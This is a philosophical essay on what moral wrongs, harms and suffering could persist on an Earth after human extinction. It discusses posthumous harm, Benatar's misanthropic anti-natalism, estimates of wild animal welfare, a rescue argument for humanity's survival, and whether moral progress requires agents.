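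The harm occurs when the bomb goes off in year 100, and the deer exist then. It makes no difference that they did not exist when the man acted. Heathwood (2026), in *Posthumous Harm*, describes a company that dumps toxic waste near the house where a boy called Jules will be born two years later. The dumping may harm Jules even though he did not exist at the time. Many philosophers think a victim has to exist when the bad thing happens to him, but hardly anyone thinks he has to exist when somebody causes it.

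The man does wrong in year 0, when he sets the timer. As long as he lives he can dig the bomb up, and every year he leaves it in the ground he arguably does wrong again. The same goes for a neighbour who knows about the bomb and could safely disarm it. When the last of these people dies, nobody can do any further wrong in connection with the bomb, although it won't hurt anything for at least another sixty years. The explosion causes terrible suffering that results from someone's earlier wrongdoing, but nobody does wrong on the day it happens.

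It is harder to say when "he acted wrongly" becomes true. If an act is wrong because of the risks a person knowingly takes, the statement is true as soon as he sets the timer, and it stays true even if damp ruins the detonator. Some philosophers think an act's actual results determine whether it is wrong. On their view, a ruined detonator might mean that he did nothing wrong, and an explosion on an Earth without people seems to determine whether what he did a century earlier was wrong.

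This can be explained without supposing that the future changes the past. Heathwood imagines a smoker, Mia, who announces that today's cigarette is her last. If she smokes again in five years, that makes it true that today's was not her last, but it doesn't affect anything in the past. The American philosopher George Pitcher gave a similar example in 1984. If someone blew the world to pieces during the next presidency, he wrote, it would be true even now that Ronald Reagan was the second-to-last president.

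The philosopher Michael Hauskeller objects to this example in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead* (2017). He argues that if it is already true that there will be only one more president, nobody can bring about a second, and the future is not open. Someone who agrees with him will say that before the explosion there was no fact about whether the bomb would kill any deer. But whether that fact existed all along or only from year 100, it is a fact about what the man did in year 0, so neither view adds a wrong act to the later world.

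### Harm to people who are already dead

Pitcher mainly wanted to show that later events can harm people who have died. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defended a similar view in the same year. If they are right, the bomb might harm people who are already dead, as well as deer.

Suppose a woman of the last generation spent thirty years restoring a wetland in the valley, hoping it would flourish for centuries, and the explosion drains it. On Pitcher's account, an event harms someone if it goes against her more important desires and interests, whether or not she ever finds out. A man whose friends despise him behind his back seems worse off for it, even if he dies thinking they loved him. On this account, the explosion harms the woman as she was when alive, and she suffers that harm during her life. According to *The vulnerability of the dead*, Feinberg thought the harm begins when the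 person acquires the interest that is later defeated.

That essay supports the view with the case of Priam, the king of Troy. If he had died while the Greek fleet was still at sea, he would have looked back contentedly on his life, yet it would be odd to say that all had been well with him. The essay contrasts him with an invented painter, Vin Gough, who dies poor and despairing and then becomes famous. His fame doesn't seem to have made his life any better. The essay suggests that whether events after death affect how well a life went depends on what the person cared about most. A lazier Priam who wanted only his own comfort would lose nothing when Troy fell after his death, and a painter who worked for posterity would gain from its admiration.

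Critics reply that harm has to change someone's body or mind for the worse, and that the explosion changes nothing in the woman. Another objection concerns desires that people no longer have. Heathwood discusses an example from the American philosopher Richard Brandt, whose six-year-old son wanted to ride a roller coaster on his own fiftieth birthday. If the son no longer wants to at fifty, staying at home seems no misfortune for him, and the dead have no desires left either. Defenders can answer that the woman, unlike the boy, never changed her mind, though Heathwood doubts that this is enough. Even if the son had lost the desire through a blow to the head, it would still seem safe to ignore it.

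Hauskeller adds that on Pitcher's view a life would never be complete. A writer's life would get worse when his great book burned, better when someone found a copy two centuries later, and worse again when people forgot it. In a world without humans, a dead person's life could keep getting worse for a million years, whenever a flood or fire undid something that person had cared about.

Hauskeller concludes that we can wrong the dead but not harm them. He compares harming people to kicking them, which requires them to be there, and wronging people to remembering them, which we can do long after they have gone. The comparison is good, but remembering still requires someone to do it. If a widower promised his wife that he would tend her grave and doesn't bother, he wrongs her. If he and everyone else die, weeds cover the grave, but nobody has broken a promise. So even if Pitcher and Feinberg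 are right that events on an Earth without agents can be bad for people who once lived, nobody there commits a new wrong against them.

### Hens left in their cages

The man with the bomb meant to do damage, but farm animals might suffer after human extinction without anyone having intended it. May, in *5 Vital, Moral Questions About Perpetuating the Human Race*, puts the number of chickens slaughtered in the United States at about eight billion a year. Birds in closed sheds depend on people for food and water. If a virus killed every farmer within a week, the pumps would eventually stop and the hens would die of thirst in their cages.

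Suppose one farmer is still alive but lies drunk in his house for three days, neglecting his hens. By the third day he has done them a serious wrong. If he had instead died on the first morning, the hens would be just as thirsty on the third day, but he would not be neglecting them, because the dead cannot act.

If the virus came without warning, the farmers may have done nothing wrong by dying. They may still have done wrong earlier, by keeping the birds where the birds could not live without daily care. Similarly, a jailer risks a prisoner's life if only one frail guard has the key to the cell, even if that guard brings every meal on time.

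Routley's last people are sterile and know that the end is coming, so they would have decades to stop breeding hens. If they kept the sheds full until the end because they liked eggs, their wrongdoing would be grave, partly because of the hens' deaths that followed. A farmer who had tried to open the cages and collapsed on the way would have done nothing wrong that day. An observer who saw only the dead birds could not tell which had happened.

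### Wrongs that nobody recognised

Most people who eat eggs do not think they are doing anything seriously wrong. If they are mistaken, humanity might go extinct without finding out. Williams gives two reasons to expect that our society is committing some great wrong that it does not recognise.

His first argument is inductive. Nearly every past society has done dreadful things that many of its members thought acceptable. The Romans, for example, were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Like them, we are confident in our values and unable to see what later generations will see, so we should expect to have blind spots too.

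The second argument uses probability rather than history. Suppose someone is 95% sure that each of fifteen practices is not a moral catastrophe, in Williams's sense of large-scale wrongdoing. The practices might include how a country punishes criminals and how it treats the world's poor. If the fifteen judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95 to the power of fifteen, or about 46%. It is then more likely than not that at least one practice is catastrophic, even though each is unlikely to be.

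Williams considers this figure conservative because he thinks a full list would be longer and some practices deserve less than 95% confidence. He adds that a society can go wrong in opposite directions, for instance by punishing criminals too harshly or too leniently. However, the judgements might not be independent. If one sound moral outlook lay behind all fifteen, the chance that they were all right could be much higher than 46%, so the calculation is best taken as an illustration of how small doubts add up.

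Both arguments also depend on the claim that people can act wrongly without knowing it. Williams assumes moral realism here and rejects the view that an innocent mistake is always an excuse. He says that a Nazi who sincerely believed he was improving the world might deserve less punishment, but that his life was still a moral failure. Someone who thinks blameless ignorance removes the wrong altogether could accept that our society does terrible harm but deny that it does wrong.

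Suppose that killing animals for food is such a wrong, and that everyone dies before society recognizes the error. The killing stops and nobody holds the mistaken belief any longer, but it is still true that people did wrong, just as a murderer did wrong even if he died before the police suspected him. However, no society is left to discover its mistake, change its laws and compensate its victims, as Williams hopes one would. Later sections discuss whether losing the chance of repair gives us a reason to keep humanity going.

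Extinction could also be part of the unrecognised wrong. Williams includes how much we owe to our successors among the matters on which we might be badly mistaken. If a generation had a duty to protect the human future and let it end through carelessness, that might be the worst thing anyone ever did, and nobody would be left to recognise it as wrong.

### Extinction as a way of ending wrongdoing

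If our species has always done great wrongs and probably still does, someone might conclude that its disappearance would be a moral improvement. The South African philosopher David Benatar has given the most developed argument for this. He is better known for holding that coming into existence always harms the person who does so, but his misanthropic argument is about the harm new people will do to others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism* sets out the argument in two premises.

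- We have a presumptive duty not to create new members of a species that causes, and will probably go on causing, vast amounts of pain, suffering and death.
- Humans cause vast amounts of pain, suffering and death.
- Therefore, we have a presumptive duty not to create new humans.

To support the second premise, Benatar describes genocides, torture and pollution, as well as smaller cruelties such as lying and breaking confidences. Humans also slaughter more than 63 billion land animals a year for food and kill roughly 100 billion aquatic ones. By his estimate, an average meat-eater consumes at least 1,690 animals in a lifetime. To support the first premise, he asks readers to imagine people breeding another species as destructive as ours. He thinks almost everyone would condemn the breeders.

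Benatar (2015), in *The Misanthropic Argument for Anti-natalism*, argues that each of us has a presumptive duty not to have children. This duty does not permit anyone to kill people or to stop others from having children. Sufficiently good reasons could override it, but Benatar thinks this happens very rarely, if ever. Parents who hope that their child will do more good than harm can seldom know whether they are right. If everyone complied, humanity would end with the people now alive, and the last of them would probably suffer hardship.

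Benatar does not count the benefits that new people bring to later generations in their favour, because those generations would not exist if everyone followed the duty not to have children. But by the same reasoning, the harm that new people do to later generations should not count against them either. He could reply with a claim from his other argument, that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives someone. The misanthropic argument would then depend on a more controversial one. Harm to animals gives it stronger support, since many animals would exist whatever we decided about having children.

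The philosopher Todd May was more hesitant. In *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, published in the New York Times, May (2018) suggested that human extinction would be a tragedy and might also be a good thing. He meant tragedy in the dramatic sense, where a character such as Lear does a serious wrong and still has our sympathy. He thought humanity does wrong through climate change, factory farming and the spread of its population into wild places, but has our sympathy because art, science and an advanced kind of reason would disappear with it.

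To weigh the two sides, May asked how many human lives it would be worth sacrificing to save the works of Shakespeare, and answered that even one innocent life would be too many. He argued that if our achievements are not worth one human life, they can hardly justify the suffering of billions of animals, unless animals matter vastly less than we do. But refusing to sacrifice a person for the plays may show only that we think it wrong to sacrifice people. Many of us would also refuse to kill one person to save five, and we don't think five lives are worth less than one. May's other example avoids this difficulty. If a bomb were about to go off in the Louvre, rescuers would save a few visitors and leave the paintings. This shows that people rank lives above works of art, but extinction would also prevent all the future lives in which people might make and enjoy art.

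May qualified his claim heavily. In the full essay, which Gulf News reprinted, he set aside whether humans deserve to die out and acknowledged that wild animals often kill one another in horrible ways. He did not ask people now alive to end their lives, since they have much to lose, though he said he had no final answer on that point. He also did not want to claim "for sure" that extinction would make the world better off. According to Delight Springs (2026), a philosophy blog that quotes his later book *Should We Go Extinct?*, he later called the essay "very preliminary thoughts".

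In a summary of the book, May still maintains that animal suffering would fall sharply without us. May wrongly states that each American eats a cow a year, or 65 in a lifetime. The 32 million cows counted in the summary come to about a tenth of a cow per person. This error does not affect the larger totals. Much of the summary is about what would make our continued existence easier to justify, such as cutting back factory farming while ensuring that poor people can still afford to eat.

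Current Affairs' *Against Human Extinction* (2018) had made a similar point in reply to the 2018 essay, asking why we should not just stop destroying the world. The essay assumed that the destructive practices would continue and probably grow. If so, people could improve but never would, so the disagreement is partly about what people are likely to do.

### Removing wrongdoers and meeting obligations

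If a man dies owing his former employees a year's wages, he is no longer withholding the money, but they are no better off and he has not done what he ought to have done. Similarly, if humanity owes better treatment to the animals it farms, dying out would end the mistreatment without meeting the obligation.

Williams considers a society that tries to avoid guilt by affecting the world as little as possible, perhaps even by letting itself go extinct. It might reduce its chance of committing something like murder or slavery, but it would fail in any duties it has to help others, and it would learn nothing that could improve its conduct. He calls this a recipe for "eternally failing" to meet those duties. That is true of a cautious society that survives, but an extinct society fails only until its end, because afterwards nobody is left who could help.

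The reply works well against anyone who thinks the absence of wrongdoing is a moral achievement. If a school abolishes its exams, no pupil will fail one, but the pupils won't have learned more as a result. An Earth without agents contains no injustice between people, but also no fairness or kindness. Someone who thinks wrongdoing makes a world worse in itself can still count its absence as a gain, but she needs to explain why acting well doesn't make a world better in itself. If it does, extinction would also remove something good.

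The reply is much weaker against a version of the argument that counts only outcomes. Benatar's premises concern the pain and death that humans cause, and they would apply equally to a destructive species that was incapable of wrongdoing. He doesn't have to claim that an extinct humanity has met its obligations. Whether people reform or die out matters to our moral record, but if the lives of caged hens are so bad that it would be better for there to be no caged hens, then empty sheds are better in either case.

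Another objection, if sound, would defeat both versions. Van Niekerk (2022) argues that a moral case for human non-existence makes no sense, because it needs morally responsible people to recognize it, and Benatar proposes a future without them. But an argument only needs people who can consider it when it is made. People today can judge a future without people, just as a woman can make a will about what should happen after her death.

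A defender of humanity can do better by disputing the comparison, because extinction may be better than another thousand years of factory farming but still much worse than a future in which people close the farms and look after the animals they have bred. If we judge by outcomes alone, the case for extinction then depends on how likely that reform is and how much the animals we left behind would suffer without us.

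## Animal suffering on an Earth without humans

Most animals are wild, so closing every farm would leave most of them in the same situation. In *Wild animal ethics*, Sebo puts the number of humans and domesticated animals alive at any time in the billions and the number of wild animals in the quintillions (a quintillion is a billion billion). Most wild animals die within days of birth. If their lives contain more suffering than enjoyment, an Earth without humans could remain a terrible place for hundreds of millions of years. This would be a moral catastrophe only in the broad sense, because no one would be doing wrong.

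Of all the evils that might outlast humans, animal suffering requires the fewest philosophical assumptions to recognize as bad. We can judge it bad without deciding whether unseen beauty has value or whether the dead can be harmed. *Moral Considerability*, a chapter of the book *Animal Ethics in the Wild*, reviews the main theories of what makes a life go well and finds that suffering is bad for an animal on any plausible version of them. Even someone who thinks that only satisfying desires matters can hardly deny that a dog in pain wants the pain to stop. Setting aside views on which nothing is bad unless someone judges it so, the main question is how much suffering and enjoyment wild animals experience.

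### Most animals die young

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng made the best-known case for the pessimistic answer. In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), he proposed a science that would study the welfare of living things, by which he meant their enjoyment minus their suffering. He started from the number of offspring that animals have. A bullfrog lays between 6,000 and 20,000 eggs in a brood, and an American lobster lays about 8,500 at a spawning. If the population stays roughly the same size, each mother leaves on average only one daughter that lives long enough to breed. Nearly all the others starve or are eaten.

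Ng thought that an animal that manages to mate probably has a good life overall and that one that dies before mating probably has a bad one. He illustrated this with made-up numbers. Suppose each adult has ten offspring, of which three survive. If a survivor's life is worth +2 and a short life is worth −1, the ten lives add up to 6 − 7 = −1. If each adult had five offspring and two survived, the total would be 4 − 3 = +1. Large broods therefore tend to mean more suffering, even if no individual is worse off.

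The comparison between eggs and survivors exaggerates the problem, because an egg eaten before it develops a nervous system doesn't suffer. Failing to breed isn't always a sign of a bad life either. Most worker ants never reproduce, as the researcher Michelle Graham has pointed out, and that tells us little about how their lives go.

Counting lives can also mislead. Suppose a fish hatches 1,000 young, 999 of which die after a day, while the last lives for three years. The 999 live a total of 999 days and the survivor lives 1,095, more than half of all the days lived. If each of the survivor's days is worth +1 and each short life is worth −1, the total is +96. If each short life is worth −2, the total is −903.

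The argument from early death therefore depends on dying being much worse than an ordinary day is good. The essayist Brian Tomasik accepts this, writing in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* that he would give up several years of life to avoid the pain of an average death in the wild. He concludes that most animals, except perhaps those that live longer than about three years, probably experience more suffering than enjoyment. His approach is reasonable for a rabbit or a rat, but it is less clear that a person's dread of such a death is good evidence of what a newly hatched insect feels.

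### Ng's model and its correction

Ng also made a mathematical argument. In his model, feelings work as rewards and penalties. A deer that enjoys eating and suffers when it starves will look for food, and the bigger the gap between the two feelings, the harder it will look. But feelings use up resources such as energy, and each extra unit of resources produces less feeling than the one before. Ng assumed that this is equally true of enjoyment and suffering, with the same amount of resources producing the same amount of either.

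Let *n* be the number of animals that fail to breed for each one that succeeds, *e* the resources that go into the enjoyment of a success, *s* the resources that go into the suffering of a failure, and *F* the function that turns resources into feeling. Natural selection maximizes the gap in feeling between success and failure, *F(e) + F(s)*, within a fixed budget for *e + ns*. The budget multiplies *s* by *n* because there are *n* failures for each success. If failure is common, each failing animal suffers less than a successful one enjoys, but there are many more failures. Ng concluded that total suffering must exceed total enjoyment, which he called the Buddhist Premise.

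Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found a mistake in the proof. The budget is used most efficiently when *F′(s) = nF′(e)*, where *F′* is the extra feeling that one more unit of resources would produce. Total suffering, *nF(s)*, is then greater than total enjoyment, *F(e)*, only if *F(s)F′(s)* is greater than *F(e)F′(e)*. Since *F* times *F′* is half the slope of *F* squared, suffering is sure to predominate if the slope of *F* squared falls as resources increase. Ng had thought it was enough for the slope of *F* itself to fall. If *F* is the square root, for example, its slope falls but the slope of its square is constant, so suffering and enjoyment balance exactly.

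Groff and Ng also tried a logarithmic function. For a species in which 99 of every 100 young fail and the budget for feeling is small, their formulas give each failing animal 0.01 units of suffering and the successful one 4.6 units of enjoyment, so total enjoyment exceeds total suffering by about 4.6 to 1. If the budget is three times as large, each failing animal suffers 0.7 units, or about 70 units across all 99, while the successful animal enjoys 5.3. Nobody knows which budget is realistic for any species. In a talk on the paper, Groff suggested that a larger budget might correspond to a bigger animal or more intense experiences, but warned against reading much into this.

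So Ng, as co-author, withdrew his general conclusion. The corrected model leaves open whether suffering or enjoyment predominates. As Groff said in the talk, the correction does not directly challenge the simpler argument that most animals have a short life and a bad death.

The model does give one reason for optimism. With the larger budget, a failing animal suffers about 1.4 units in a species where half the young fail, but only 0.7 where 99% fail. Suffering that happens to nearly every animal uses a lot of resources, so natural selection would make it milder. *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* (2026) accepts that this may be true of mayflies, which live for only a day or two as adults and have little use for learning to protect their legs. But a sea turtle that survives its first weeks may need its flippers for another 50 to 80 years. Every breeding turtle has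 survived those weeks, and pain has helped it avoid injury for decades. Natural selection has no obvious way to delay that capacity for pain until the most dangerous weeks have passed, so a hatchling caught by a gull may feel pain at full strength.

The same essay argues that hunger would not fade just because it was common, since an animal that got used to being hungry would stop looking for food. Natural selection also does little about arthritis in old animals that have already bred. These are good reasons not to be reassured by the corrected model, and Groff himself agrees that such theoretical arguments deserve relatively little weight. *Extending animal welfare science to include wild animals* (Veit and Browning, 2021) adds that the 1995 paper contained no empirical data and that other writers kept repeating its conclusion after the correction.

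### The case for happier lives

Heather Browning, a philosopher and former zookeeper, and Walter Veit give the more optimistic case in The Conversation's *What is life like as a wild animal?*. They think pessimists pay too much attention to how animals die. An antelope eaten alive by hyenas dies within minutes but may have lived for years. Its death may also hurt less than it appears to. A surge of adrenaline often blocks pain at first in badly injured people, and studies suggest something similar may happen in animals.

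Browning and Veit also list good experiences that are easy to overlook, such as eating, resting, playing and exploring. They suggest that simply being alive may feel slightly pleasant to an animal. Depressed people often lose the motivation to do anything, and an animal in that condition would soon starve, so natural selection may have favoured animals whose ordinary state is mildly happy. They suspect that many wild animals, perhaps most, have happy lives.

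The suggestion is plausible, but fear can keep an animal moving as well as contentment can. Veit (2025), in the later chapter *The Role of Emotional Suffering in the Animal Kingdom*, accepts that an anxious animal's caution may help it live longer without making it any happier. *Most animals have bad lives* observes that a creature could want to go on living even if it suffered more than it enjoyed, so an animal's determination to stay alive doesn't prove that its life is good. The optimistic case is weakest for animals that die on their first day, since they have hardly any time to play or explore. Browning and Veit allow that suffering may outweigh enjoyment for some of these species.

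Toby Ord, a leading writer on extinction, is also unconvinced by the pessimistic view. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for discussing how to do the most good, he wrote that animals matter a great deal but that, like most people, he was "not sold on the idea" that wild animal suffering makes the biosphere bad overall. He did not say why, so his comment is not evidence about how animals live.

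Better evidence would have to come from studying particular species, but the Wild Animal Initiative's *Core Concepts* says that research may never remove all uncertainty, because welfare is subjective. Tomasik thinks most of the disagreement is about values. Replying to Groff, in *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer?*, he wrote that pleasure in some animals cannot outweigh extreme suffering in another. For him, suffering would predominate in nature even if nearly every animal were happy, as long as some suffered unbearably.

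### An example calculation

For anyone who thinks that enjoyment can outweigh suffering, the value of a future with only animals is the number of animals alive at any time, multiplied by their average welfare and by the years remaining. There are rough estimates of the number of animals and the years remaining. *Human extinction's impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored*, a draft posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives about 10¹⁸ sentient animals, which is among the higher estimates. It also gives hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable for them. If we take a low figure of 100 million years and assume for simplicity that each animal lives for one year, there would be 10²⁶ animal lives.

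Nobody has measured the average welfare of those lives, but Ng's invented numbers can serve as placeholders. In his example, average welfare per life is −0.1 for a species with ten offspring and +0.2 for a species with five.

The result also depends on which animals can feel, because nearly all animals are arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and shrimp. Sebo thinks vertebrates have a strong chance of being sentient and arthropods at least a weak one. According to Veit, researchers have produced anxiety-like states in bees, and drugs that relieve anxiety in humans have calmed crayfish after electric shocks. This suggests that some arthropods have internal states that work like fear, though it doesn't prove that they feel anything.

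Sebo assumes for the sake of argument that only 1% of wild animals have any welfare, and that a wild animal has on average only 1% as much welfare as a human or domesticated animal. The table uses both percentages slightly differently. It treats 1% of wild animals as certainly sentient and shows what happens if the other 99%, mostly insects, are sentient too.

| Who is sentient, and their average welfare per life | Total over 100 million years |
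|---|---|
| All of them, at −0.1 | −10²⁵ |
| All of them, at +0.2 | +2 × 10²⁵ |
| Only the 1%, at +0.2 | +2 × 10²³ |
| The 1% at +0.2 and the other 99% at −0.1 | −9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| The same, but the 99% can feel only a hundredth as much | +1.0 × 10²³ |

The first two rows differ only in average welfare. The larger animals have equally good lives in the third and fourth rows, but the total turns negative because the insects can suffer. The last row shows that insect sentience alone doesn't determine whether the total is negative, since an insect may be able to suffer only slightly. The totals leave out mites and nematode worms, which may far outnumber all other animals combined.

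The calculation shows that a small change in its most important input could be the difference between an enormous good and an enormous evil. Because that input is invented, the calculation can't show whether the future would be good or bad.

### What changes when humans disappear

Wild animals already suffer, so the effect of human extinction on animal suffering depends on what people are doing to animals now. Farms and laboratories would close, ending some of the most intense suffering that people cause. Insect and fish farming are growing quickly, so extinction a few decades from now may end much more of this suffering. According to the draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, predators would probably kill most domestic animals, while dogs and horses might become more like their wild ancestors.

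Forests would grow back over fields and car parks, so wild animals might multiply. The most cited estimate is Tomasik's very cautious suggestion that humans have reduced wild animal numbers by perhaps 5% or 10%. If 5% of 10¹⁸ animals came back, there would be 50 quadrillion more. Even if farms held 100 billion animals at a time, that would be 500,000 extra wild animals for every farm animal spared. Almost all of the extra animals would be very small, so how much this matters again depends on whether, and how much, insects suffer.

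If only vertebrates and a few larger invertebrates such as octopuses can suffer, the end of farming could matter more than anything that happened in the wild. Some vertebrate populations might even fall. The draft reports that fishing may have increased the number of fish. It also predicts more large animals in a world without people, but that would not necessarily mean more animals in total. Sebo likewise warns that when one population shrinks, another may grow in its place. He concludes that we know very little about how human activity affects individual wild animals.

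The disaster that killed humanity could also do lasting damage to other species. *Long-Run Human Impact On Wild Animal Suffering*, an essay whose author thinks most wild lives are bad, examines the aftermath of earlier mass extinctions. After the one that wiped out the dinosaurs, ocean plankton communities were unstable for about 1.8 million years, and the number of species took about 10 million years to recover. The survivors of mass extinctions tend to be small, short-lived animals that have many young, and Ng would expect these to have the worst lives. The author nevertheless expects fewer animals overall, since damaged ecosystems produce less food. This conclusion rests partly on a ranking of habitats by number of arthropods that came from ChatGPT, which is not a reliable source. A recovery lasting 10 million years would also take up only a tenth of the period in the table.

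The years just after human extinction could be worse for animals than the long-run average. Animals are suited to the conditions in which they evolved, so most sudden changes are likely to make their lives harder. City pigeons, for instance, would lose the food that people drop.

Earth might not stay wild without humans. The forum draft discusses whether another technological species might evolve, farm other animals and perhaps invent new ways of making them suffer. That species might also take animals into space. Or machines that had replaced humans might leave no sentient animals alive, so there would be no animal welfare on Earth, good or bad. The draft gives no probabilities for these outcomes.

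### The rescue argument

If an Earth without humans would contain a great deal of suffering, someone might see this as a reason to keep humans alive, because only a moral agent could set out to reduce it. Animals sometimes help one another, but a deer cannot decide to treat every deer in the forest for parasites. Humans are the only known moral agents, so if they died out, the only known source of deliberate relief would disappear.

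Ord uses this idea to explain why his work concentrates on humanity. He thinks that if humans die out, there will be, as far as we know, "nothing at all striving to shape the future of Earth" towards what is good or just. He thinks the case for protecting humanity is strongest when it rests on what humans can do as moral agents, rather than on what happens to them as moral patients. He leaves open whether most of the value humans create will be in human or animal lives.

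The argument doesn't depend on wild lives being bad overall. Most people think the average human life is good and still want to cure malaria. Similarly, even if most deer have happy lives, it would be good to help the ones that don't.

The case for human help is strongest for the kinds of suffering that natural selection does little to reduce. Gut worms and arthritis are two examples that a vet could treat. An animal can groom ticks from its skin, but it cannot remove a worm from its gut. The worm often benefits from keeping its host alive, so the pain may continue for years. Natural selection does little to reduce arthritis in old animals because it comes after they have bred.

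Ng's work suggests a more ambitious possibility, that if people could lower animals' birth rates, far fewer young might die while the number of adults stayed the same. In a standard model of two competing species, the sizes at which their populations settle do not depend on how fast they breed. But an animal that escaped the limit on breeding would leave more descendants, so somebody would probably have to maintain the limit, and a world without agents would have nobody to do that.

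The strength of this reason depends on what people would do if they survived, and they may never try to help wild animals. Sebo estimates that wild animals experience more than 99% of all suffering and receive less than 1% of society's support. *Why I No Longer Prioritize Wild Animal Welfare* expresses doubt that the work is very promising, even over the next 300 years. Ng himself later recommended helping farmed animals first, partly because people know so little about wild ones.

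But 300 years is very short compared with the hundreds of millions of years that animals may have left, and attitudes are already changing. Ord recalls that when he first looked into the subject, almost twenty years before his comment, researchers found it strange to think about the lives of individual wild animals. Veit and Browning say that by 2021 philosophers, campaigners and policy-makers were discussing the subject widely. Discussion is still a long way from large-scale action, so this change supports only a small chance of rescue.

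People who tried to help might also make things worse. Sebo points out that a person who saves an animal may expose it to a more painful death later or deprive another animal of a meal. Giving contraceptives to predators could affect every species in an ecosystem in ways that nobody could predict. *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026) acknowledges this risk and defends a precautionary approach to helping. Caution would favour small projects, such as treating one disease in one population and checking the results, but it would also leave most wild animals without help for a very long time.

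The most serious risk is that humans spread wild nature to other planets. Suppose that wild nature is bad overall, and that people have a one in ten chance of ending the suffering on Earth and a one in a thousand chance of filling 1,000 other planets with animals. On average, human survival would then remove a tenth of an Earth's worth of suffering and add a whole Earth's worth. Tomasik refers to this danger when he writes that the first priority should be to ensure that future human intelligence is used "to prevent wild-animal ...".

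Humans may be unlikely to spread wild animals to other planets. Ord has described how much humanity could do for animal life beyond Earth, but he says he is not proposing to take animals to other planets and that people should think long and hard before using such power. *Don't overupdate* argues that even people who think nature is happy overall would have better ways to create happiness than copying it. Still, people might spread animals for their beauty, or as a side effect of making a planet habitable for themselves. Because this could happen on many planets, advocates of the rescue argument need some reason to think it is much less likely than rescue.

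*Long-Run Human Impact* gives people who think wild animals' lives are bad a different reason to want humans to survive. As long as civilisation lasts, it will take up land and keep wild animal numbers down, even if nobody intends to help. But the argument works only if these animals' lives really are bad, and it too fails if humans take wild nature into space.

Other people reject rescue because they think we should respect wild animals' autonomy, their capacity to live in their own way, by leaving them alone. On this view, animal suffering after humans were gone might still be bad, but humans should not have prevented most of it anyway, so losing the chance to do so would be a smaller loss. The view is easier to accept for a wolf with its own territory and pack than for a turtle that a gull eats ten minutes after it hatches. The turtle has hardly any life of its own to respect, and letting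 it die does nothing for its freedom.

Sebo thinks both sides could agree in practice to reduce the suffering that humans cause, when they can do so respectfully and effectively. If humans went extinct, even this would be impossible, because nobody would be left to help the animals. The carbon dioxide people have added to the air could take about 100,000 years to disappear completely, and animals would still be living with its effects.

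## What moral progress is and whether it needs agents

If a run of hard winters killed off a worm that lives in the guts of deer, millions of deer would escape years of pain. The Earth would be a better place, although nobody had set out to help the deer. Whether this would be moral progress depends on what the phrase means, and people use it for at least three kinds of improvement.

Moral beliefs can improve, as when people stop thinking that some races are born to serve others. Conduct and institutions can improve, as when a country closes its slave markets. The state of the world can also improve, as when fewer children die of measles, whatever the cause. According to *Vindicating Moral Progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021), philosophers sometimes call changes in moral attitudes "narrow" progress and changes such as falling child mortality "wide" progress, because mortality can fall without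 any change in moral attitudes.

### The abolition of slavery

Philosophers' most frequently cited example of moral progress is the abolition of slavery in Britain and the United States, according to *The Concept of Moral Progress* (Albersmeier 2022). Abolition involved all three kinds of improvement. Buchanan and Powell's *The Evolution of Moral Progress* describes a growing recognition during the abolitionist movement that Africans had the same basic moral status as everyone else. Laws changed too, and the slave trade is now illegal in every country, according to Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices*. As a result, far fewer people live under the most extreme forms of slavery.

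These improvements did not all happen together. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that many people in Britain believed the slave trade was immoral long before Parliament ended it, and that collective shame and a concern for honour moved them to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* cites his argument as evidence that reasoning alone may not change much. If he is right, beliefs in Britain improved many years before conduct did. Conduct can also improve first. A parliament might ban the slave trade only to ruin a rival's sugar plantations, while its members remain indifferent to the enslaved.

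The state of the world can improve while beliefs and laws stay the same. For example, after an earthquake wrecks the port on a plantation island, the enslaved people might take the remaining ships and sail to safety. They would be free, even though no owner had changed his mind and slavery was still legal.

With no agents present, only this last kind of improvement could occur. Nobody would have moral beliefs that could get better. Wolves might become gentler over thousands of years, but not for moral reasons. Any institutions would be machinery that people had left running.

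### Understanding moral concepts better

In an influential account, *The Idea of Moral Progress*, Moody-Adams (1999) holds that moral beliefs improve when people gain a deeper grasp of moral concepts they already have, and that practices improve when people put that understanding into their behaviour or institutions. For example, people who once applied the concept of equality only to relations among men may come to see that it also applies between men and women.

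Moody-Adams denies that moral progress involves wholly new moral concepts, because people could not understand such concepts or pass them on. She therefore attributes the moral failures of past societies to their refusal to examine what they were doing, rather than to ignorance of new moral ideas. On this account, a slaveholder who prized his own liberty already had the concept he needed to see what was wrong with owning someone else.

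Buchanan and Powell think Moody-Adams's account covers only part of moral progress. They list ten types, of which better moral concepts are one. People can also become more motivated to do what they already believe is right, reason more consistently, or stop condemning harmless things such as interracial marriage. Buchanan and Powell also doubt that all the concepts are old. The concept of sexual harassment, for example, allowed victims to say what was wrong with how others treated them. Someone could describe this as a deeper grasp of justice, but Moody-Adams would need a way to tell a deeper grasp of an old concept from a new concept, and Buchanan and Powell say she does not provide one.

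Another objection is that if progress in practice means acting on a deeper understanding, the understanding has to come first, but it may instead come from the practice. *The dynamics of moral progress* argues that changes in belief and institutions are deeply intertwined, and that the main cause of progress is change in the social and economic conditions in which people make moral judgements. For example, villagers who have taken their disputes to a woman judge for ten years may come to believe in equality as a result.

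None of these objections allows for moral progress without agents. New social conditions lead to moral progress by affecting how people judge and act. Every type of moral progress on Buchanan and Powell's list is an improvement in how somebody thinks, feels or behaves. Albersmeier treats a concept as a way of thinking, so on her view the concept of justice would disappear with the last being who could think about it. Other philosophers regard concepts as abstract objects that would still exist, but even on their view, only a mind could come to grasp a concept better.

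### Moral powers and lucky improvements

Whether the deer losing their worms counts as moral progress depends on how broadly the term is defined. Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021), in *Moral progress*, distinguish broad conceptions, which count any morally desirable change as moral progress, from narrow ones, which count only some. In their example, a tyrant dies of cancer and his subjects are better off, but nobody has exercised any moral capacity.

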